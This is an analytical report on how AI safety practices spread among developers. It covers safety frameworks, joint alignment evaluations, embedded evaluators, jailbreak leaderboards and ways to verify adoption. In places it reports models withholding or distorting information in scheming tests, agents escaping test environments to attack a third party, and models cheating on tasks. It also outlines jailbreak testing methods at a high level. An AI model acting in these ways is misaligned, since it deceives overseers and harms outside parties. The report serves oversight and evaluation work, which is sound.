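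Public comparisons of different developers' models make it harder for a developer to believe that a problem affects only its rivals. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported tests, run with Apollo Research, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. OpenAI also gave its own models extra training to reduce this behaviour. The rate in o3 fell from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent, although the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

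### When listeners change their minds

The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (2001) studied how European norms on citizenship and minorities reached Germany and Ukraine. In *Why Comply?*, he proposed that people are more open to persuasion when they face a new and uncertain situation and have few ingrained beliefs that conflict with the message. He also argued that persuasion works better when the speaker is a respected member of a group that the listeners belong to or want to join, offers reasons without lecturing or making demands, and talks to them in private, away from political pressure.

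Researchers at a rival developer are often easier to persuade than its chief executive. They work on problems that nobody fully understands, and many know and respect researchers at competing companies. A chief executive who has told investors for years that the dangers are exaggerated has a position to defend, and is unlikely to regard a competitor's chief executive as neutral. Antitrust lawyers may also discourage the two executives from talking in private.

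The leader should therefore choose the speaker carefully, since a former colleague or an independent evaluator may be more persuasive than the leader's own executives. The speaker could bring the raw test records, ask what result would change the listener's mind, and help run that test on the follower's model, although none of this solves a governance problem.

Private discussion also conflicts with public comparison. A follower that hears about a fault privately can fix it without public embarrassment, but it can also ignore the fault because nobody outside the discussion knows about it. Software security flaws pose a similar problem, and researchers who find one often tell the company first and publish after a fixed delay. A leader could do the same when it finds a dangerous behavior in a rival's model.

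### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. It hoped the policy would discipline its own staff and start a "race to the top", in which competition pushes developers to improve their safeguards.

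| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a framework in a test version | 3 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework | 8 |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 | 8 |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, a South Korean company, and Magic, an American start-up, publish frameworks | 9–11 |
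| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework | 17 |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (in draft) publish frameworks | 17–18 |

The dates fit persuasion by example better for Anthropic's first two followers than for the other nine. Seven of the eleven published close to the Paris deadline. They had made a public promise to governments and would have looked bad arriving without a framework. Six of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral, are not in the table.

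Even OpenAI's framework is uncertain evidence of Anthropic's influence. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit, and OpenAI replied that it was already preparing a policy of this kind. METR, under an earlier name, had helped Anthropic develop the idea of such policies and was also promoting it to other developers. Anthropic's example may have sped up OpenAI's decision without being the main reason for it.

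Critics most often object that Meta took 17 months. They argue that competition may encourage a developer that already cares about its reputation for safety, but does not bring in every developer whose models could do harm. A race to the top can raise the industry's highest standard without raising its lowest, which matters more if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

This is a good objection to relying on the race alone, but Anthropic also wanted the frameworks to become industry standards or to inform laws. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's Code of Practice, now require them, so the early adopters influenced companies that they had not persuaded.

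### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which removed the promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against the theft of a model by a foreign state, which Anthropic had planned for its more capable models, is now among its recommendations for the industry.

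Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused, less careful developers could take the lead, and the developer that paused would then lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also admits that two hopes behind the original policy had failed. It had expected that a model reaching a dangerous level would alert other companies and governments, but it often could not tell whether a model had reached that level. The US government had also moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness.

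The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had reached the next level, because announcing it would have committed the company to expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It also promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to grade its progress on them publicly. Anthropic still does most of the assessment itself, because outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

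Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. But many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Version 3 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other signatories said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

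Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding the reports and the roadmap. This is plausible, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But if a company later weakened its framework, that would not prove that Anthropic was the cause. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The evidence would be better if a company cited version 3 when it dropped a promise, or copied the removal of the pause but left out the risk reports.

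In Version 3, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided the cost is similar. This could help good practices spread, because a smaller developer could influence Anthropic's safeguards by publishing its own results and costs. Anthropic could still refuse because of cost, so the developer should also publish enough detail for outsiders to check whether a refusal is reasonable.

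### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. The main findings are in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and a parallel report by OpenAI (2025).

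| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Subjects** | Flattery of users, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements and scheming |
| **Good results** | o3 was often as good as Anthropic's best models or better | Claude did best when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions |
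| **Bad results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for drugs and bombs | Claude resisted some attacks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests for false statements |

Neither company treated the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic ran many of its tests with software designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of all records. A developer that dislikes a rival's findings can reasonably suspect mistakes of this kind. The two reports are still more credible than advertising, because each company published results in which the other's models did better than its own.

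The exercise met several of Checkel's conditions. Specialists who understood each other's work exchanged findings privately before publishing them. But the exercise confirmed existing beliefs more than it changed them. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of these weaknesses, but it released the model before the reports came out, so we can't credit the exercise with the improvement.

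Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have repeated their joint alignment tests. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising, and thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers. Commercial relations may also have discouraged another round. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Two companies that want to continue such an exchange should agree in advance that safety testing will go on during a commercial dispute.

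### The crisis of July to September 2026

An incident in July 2026 partly tested Ikenberry and Kupchan's crisis hypothesis. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR reported in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigation also showed how little outsiders could check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

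Like OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had let agents escape from test environments, so OpenAI could not treat the problem as bad luck and Anthropic could not treat it as OpenAI's alone. During British safety tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A source told Axios that in some cases the companies involved had not fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access.

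Anthropic also faced pressure from inside, as researchers left and spoke publicly about the threat to human survival. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment.

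Altman's answer fits the hypothesis fairly well. After a shock, one developer proposed a specific practice, and another that needed to regain trust accepted it almost at once. But OpenAI already agreed with the principle. Ten months earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described independent assessments as critical. OpenAI changed only how much access it was willing to promise.

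The attack also gave developers a technical reason to change their minds. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this testing could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which outsiders can't check by questioning the model. Apollo had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

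Meta's response is evidence against a widespread change of mind among developers. Mark Zuckerberg concluded the opposite from the same events, arguing that developers had enough incentive to be careful without coordinating.

### What happened to the promise of embedded evaluators

Amodei and Altman had promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Amodei added that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Negotiations soon became difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people with knowledge of the talks. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

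Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of the report. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

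By late November, the two companies had made the following arrangements.

| Evaluator | Scale | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access comparable to an employee's | A small team for a very large company |
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, at Anthropic | Details still to settle when Anthropic announced it | Anthropic pays for the work and has other business with Accenture |
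| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to and can withhold some information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment under discussion | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
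| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI gave few details | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the original promise, but a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubted that six people could audit a leading developer, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The weakness of the arrangement with Faculty is commercial. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

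OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the engagements are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it may give evaluators more access later.

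Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes some terms of its arrangement with OpenAI that are worth copying. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also describe how a removal affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't confirm independently, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing the information. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

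Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right that the researchers broke its rules, employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less, so developers should tell staff in writing what they may share with evaluators.

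### Whether persuasion explains what OpenAI did

Altman may have made his promise because the attack and Amodei's argument convinced him. He may also have wanted to repair OpenAI's reputation or make new laws less likely. He made the promise before the White House Accord and two months before California sued OpenAI, so neither caused it, though both could have influenced the agreements OpenAI signed in November.

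Reputation probably explains part of the promise. Amodei's essay was public and named a specific commitment, so silence from OpenAI would have invited an unfavourable comparison. Checkel's conditions also support this explanation, since an open appeal from a competitor is nearly the opposite of a private conversation with a trusted colleague. Both companies were also considering selling shares to the public, and investors would have wanted to know the problem was under control.

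If reputation was OpenAI's main motive, we would expect it to adopt the parts the public could see quickly and resist on the details. That is roughly what happened, but sincere managers who discovered how burdensome access would be could have acted the same way. Anthropic, which had proposed the practice, also bargained over publication. A company can believe in outside evaluation and still worry that an evaluator will take its methods to a rival.

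The people inside OpenAI may also have had different motives. In the week he left, Balesni asked his colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised access. By his account, nobody had a good answer. He and perhaps others believed in the practice, while whoever set the terms was more cautious. OpenAI had reached formal adoption by September and the beginnings of working adoption by November. It is not yet possible to tell from its conduct whether it has internalised the practice, because it is still under pressure from courts, customers and the press.

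### Whether safety advocacy serves the leader's own interests

Anthropic's critics say that it uses safety to sell products and hold back competitors. A reputation for caution can attract customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands. Slowing the whole industry could also protect a company already near the front. When Anthropic's promise to pause became hard to keep, the company removed it, with an argument that also suited its business.

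Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic does less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning requires. They argue that if no company can safely slow down alone, binding rules should be near the top of Anthropic's agenda.

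Anthropic's defenders can point out that it lost government work by refusing the Pentagon's demands, and that it could not have known the public would reward it for refusing. It has also published results that reflect badly on its own models and let METR see inside the company. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* urges governments to act soon and proposes, among other things, building the means to contain or shut down AI systems that escape their developers' control. Many researchers with no stake in Anthropic share its concerns.

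A leading developer that promotes a safety practice may both believe in it and profit from it, and whatever its motive, the practice may or may not reduce risk. Developers that are behind should be most suspicious of proposals that would preserve the current ranking, such as an agreement to slow down while the leader is ahead. They have less reason to suspect a test that they can repeat on their own models, particularly if the leader publishes its own results first. The leader can also reduce suspicion by letting an independent evaluator present the evidence and by supporting a rule that would burden it at least as much as it burdens its rivals.

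## Checking whether a practice was adopted, and why

A leader that has paid for, imposed or argued for a practice still has to find out what the follower now does and whether the leader's effort influenced it. The leader can do this in four steps.

| Step | Evidence to look for | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish formal adoption | A dated document stating what the follower will do, and when | The promise may be vague, or another document may promise less |
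| 2. Test working adoption | Records of real releases, and outside tests of the product | Secrecy can look like failure, and an easy test can look like success |
| 3. Look for internalisation | What the follower does after a reward, penalty or public attention ends | A new pressure may have replaced the old one |
| 4. Ask whether the leader caused it | Timing, borrowed wording, testimony from insiders, and comparison with other developers | The same law, incident or customer may have influenced everyone |

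A follower that has published nothing may still test its models diligently, so a leader that finds no formal adoption should go on to the next step anyway.

### What the follower has promised

To establish formal adoption, the leader should record what the follower will do, which models this covers, what triggers the duty and who decides. It should also keep a copy, because developers revise these documents. The date of adoption can be debatable too. xAI published a framework in February 2025, but it consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline the company had accepted in Seoul.

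Some organisations score published frameworks against set criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable limits, what it will do when a model reaches them, and who is responsible. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B−. The reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

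These grades reflect more than what companies have written. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework but got a D−, which the institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation. Mistral got an F, although it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had signed the EU's Code of Practice. The institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

A developer may also have two safety policies. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework to comply with it, separate from its main policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, says this framework is much thinner than the main policy and lists levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Someone who scored only the main policy would overestimate what California can enforce.

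### What the follower does

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether AI companies kept a set of promises. Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting models' limitations and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for the answers. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

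The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average for this is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 23 in its table, because Palantir has full marks in the table and none in the abstract's calculation. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power, which suggests that governance problems are common.

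A company that scored zero in this study published no adequate evidence, but it may still have acted. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly. Scores can also be too high. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no such products, and most of those passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

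The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The table compares the grades in two of these areas with the overall grades.

| Company | Published framework | Risk testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ |
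| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Google DeepMind is the only company that did better on testing than on its framework. Five of the others did better on their frameworks, as one would expect if promising is easier than testing. But the experts chose their own weights and did not all grade every area, so a difference of one grade step means little. They also had to take companies' statements as true. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it first failed to answer the institute's survey, so the fall may partly reflect what it disclosed.

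Particular releases can provide stronger evidence than general scores, because a framework should change what happens when a model reaches a limit. Gallagher describes three releases in which she thinks a developer departed from its own framework:

- **OpenAI:** in February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's reading, this required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions, which OpenAI did not fully apply. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.
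- **Google:** its framework requires a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. The same month it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 85 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31. Google first said that the evaluation of the older model applied, then that it had done further tests, which it did not publish.
- **xAI:** its framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 72 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

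A campaign group looks for failures, so these cases do not show how often developers keep their promises. They also make developers who promise something precise look worse, because precise promises are the easiest to check. A leader that counts violations should therefore also count the checkable promises each developer made.

A count of violations will also miss a developer that avoids concluding that its model has reached a limit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's old policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but an outsider who saw only the conclusions could not have known whether it had.

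### Testing the safeguards directly

Outsiders can check some practices by testing the product instead of relying on the developer's account. In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tested the misuse safeguards of four leading models using the same *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that a model gives help its safeguards should block. It launched a public leaderboard on 29 July.

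For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500. They tested the attacks on requests about biological, chemical, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on another 24, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack *universal* if it then succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in an area.

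| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok in at least one area. Cyberattacks were the cheapest area to break, at $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted every attack, so both developers' good results held across two releases.

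The costs are useful for comparing models but are not market prices, because they are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 figure is a minimum that depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in a thousand such attacks would work. The true rate could be zero, or it could be two in a thousand, in which case a determined attacker would eventually find one that works.

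An automated grader decided whether each attack had worked. People checked 600 of its decisions and found that it had counted only 2 per cent of failed attacks as successes but had missed 24 per cent of real successes, so the counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low. Gemini's answers also had a shorter maximum length, though this cut off fewer than one in a thousand. Neither problem could plausibly explain a difference between no successful attacks and hundreds.

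The more serious limits are that FAR.AI did not use attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are often more powerful, and did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. So Claude and GPT, which resisted a set of common attacks, may still be vulnerable to others, and the detailed answers that Grok and Gemini should have refused to give may not have worked.

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested reliably gets practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting it with several layers of defence, including filters on questions and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the model's safety rules. All of these defences are publicly described,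 and other developers already use them.

This makes the standard a good measure of how far a practice has spread. A developer that fails can't say that nobody knows how to do better, although the result doesn't show what doing better would have required. In July 2026, two of the four developers tested had effective layered safeguards. The other two, Google and xAI, may have had filters, and may even have considered them adequate, so the result shows only that they had none that stopped common attacks.

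FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publishing, which helps them fix the weaknesses. But a developer could then pass a repeat of the test by blocking only the attacks in the report, while remaining open to similar ones. Repeat tests should therefore include some attacks that the developers have not seen.

The security company F5's monthly review, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), also placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a later version of the company's ranking, placed Grok 4.7 third. This suggests that xAI improved rapidly, but F5 uses a different test from FAR.AI's, and a ranking does not show what xAI changed or why.

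Developers' rankings also depend on the practice being measured. In December the start-up Gray Swan published a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating on their tasks, while Grok 4.7 cheated 51 per cent of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder, Zico Kolter, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can stop a release, so OpenAI's good results would be more convincing if someone else repeated the tests.

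Developers may soon have a common scale for such weaknesses. In November the Frontier Model Forum published a draft that rates a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that the rating is relative to what attackers can already do by other means. A jailbreak that rates a three today could rate a zero in two years even if the model doesn't change, so a leader that tracks ratings over time could mistake the drop for progress.

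### Taking the pressure away

The leader can best test whether a follower has internalised a practice by watching what it does once outside pressure ends, such as when a contract that requires testing runs out, a court order expires, or journalists lose interest in an accident. If the follower still tests its models and delays launches after bad results, it probably has its own reasons for doing so.

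The leader has to wait long enough before judging whether a follower has internalised testing, because companies are slow to dismantle practices. Suppose the leader starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the follower has internalised it. If it has, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will still be testing, whether the leader checks after six months or two years. If it has not, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will still be testing after six months, out of habit or because the staff are still there, but only a 20 per cent chance after two years. Seeing the follower still testing after six months should therefore raise the leader's estimate only to 61 per cent, while seeing it still testing after two years should raise the estimate to 83 per cent.

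A new pressure may also replace the one that ended. The countries that joined the European Union kept complying after they had gained membership, but a court could still fine them. A developer that keeps testing after a government contract ends may be doing so to satisfy an insurer. The leader should list the remaining pressures before concluding whether the adopter believes in the practice.

The White House commitments allow such a test. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, just after the period that Wang and colleagues studied, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments. A researcher could apply the same 30 questions to what the companies have disclosed since then. The answers would be most informative for practices that no new law requires, because the administration that asked for them has left office.

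To learn why a developer adopted a practice, a leader can look at what the developer does where the pressure is already weak, such as with minor products, models used only inside a company, or in countries without a relevant law. For example, xAI decided that its honesty limit did not cover a coding model, although a developer that believed in the limit would have had reason to apply it to any model that acts on a user's behalf. A leader should not remove a penalty for dangerous conduct just to see what happens.

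Another way to test a company's commitment to a practice is to see whether the company keeps it when doing so means giving up more. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 as they sought defence work. All four also weakened or dropped promises to pause. This test is harsher than withdrawing the incentive for a practice, because a company may sincerely value the practice and still abandon it if keeping it requires too great a sacrifice, but it does show roughly how much the company is willing to give up.

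### Whether the leader made the difference

Suppose a leader publishes its testing methods in March and a follower starts testing in June. The leader may have persuaded the follower, but the follower may also have been preparing for a new law due in July, or responding to a large customer that wrote to both companies in April. To claim influence, the leader has to show that without its publication the follower would have acted later, differently, or not at all.

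Timing can rule out some explanations. A follower that hired a testing team in January was not responding to something the leader published in March. A company's promise to do what it already does, as some made in the White House Accord, is also poor evidence of influence. If the follower acted later, the delay should fit the work involved. A company can copy a policy in a few weeks, but building and testing a complex set of filters takes longer.

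Shared wording is stronger evidence that one company copied another when the wording is unusual. Many frameworks refer to capability thresholds, and two companies could have taken that phrase from the same adviser or regulator. Coincidence is much less likely if one company's framework repeats an unusual definition, an arbitrary number or a mistake from another's. But the first company may have influenced only the second company's document, so shared wording is weak evidence of why the second company carries out the practice.

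People who were present when an organization decided whether to adopt a practice can say what the alternatives were and what changed their minds. Minutes and messages from the time are better evidence than later interviews, because advocates want credit for the change and managers want to say they had planned it all along. For example, FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that AI companies fix the weaknesses it finds before release. This is plausible, but confirmation from the companies' engineers would strengthen the claim.

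The leader also needs to know what happened at developers it did not influence. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on safety practices, scored 74 per cent on average, while other companies scored 41 per cent. Membership may not have caused the difference, since companies that already cared about safety, or had more money to spend on it, may have been more likely to join. The Forum's four founders, which were also the four highest scorers, set it up in the same month that they signed the commitments. The first seven companies to sign also scored 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the next eight, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what those seven already did.

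Changes over time would be better evidence. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and each scored 67 per cent at the end of that year. Suppose they had scored 50 per cent before joining, while similar companies outside the Forum rose from 45 to 52 per cent over the same period. Joining might then account for 10 points of the members' 17-point gain, since the other companies gained 7. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, and that the Forum's guidance did not also help the companies outside it. The second assumption is doubtful for anything a leader publishes, because the comparison companies can read it too.

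### An example: safeguards against biological misuse

In 2025 several developers added safeguards meant to stop their models from helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with layered filters in May, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defence in July. Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether it led the others to adopt the practice.

Formal adoption is easy to establish. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic published reasonable plans and decent evidence that they worked, but Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about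 its safeguards, and xAI said that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were.

To check for working adoption, one can first look at whether a company tests the right thing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. The tests included long virology tasks, to see whether the model could help people with little expertise. But Anthropic did not test for chemical risks, so evidence about its biological tests should not count as evidence about chemical testing.

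FAR.AI's results come a year later. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every biological attack FAR.AI tried. Gemini's 249 universal jailbreaks include any that worked in at least one of the five areas, so the total does not measure its biological safeguards. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better in the other areas. Yet FAR.AI's announcement describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area. Both can be true if the attack worked on some biological requests but on fewer than three quarters of them.

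The fall from ten universal attacks on Grok 4.3 to zero may also overstate how much xAI's biological safeguards improved. The automated grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, its worst result in any area. If it missed a third of each attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would appear to work on only 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been perfectly even, since ten attacks did reach 54 on Grok 4.3. Gray Swan's finding in December that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure is another reason for caution.

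There has been no clean test of whether developers have internalised the practice, because the pressure on them to follow it has grown since 2025. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law now cover biological risks, and a scandal would be expensive. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026, which kept these safeguards but dropped the promise to pause. That is some evidence that Anthropic has internalised the practice, though it had already paid to develop the filters. If the other three protect their cheaper and less prominent models equally well, that would be a useful sign that they have too.

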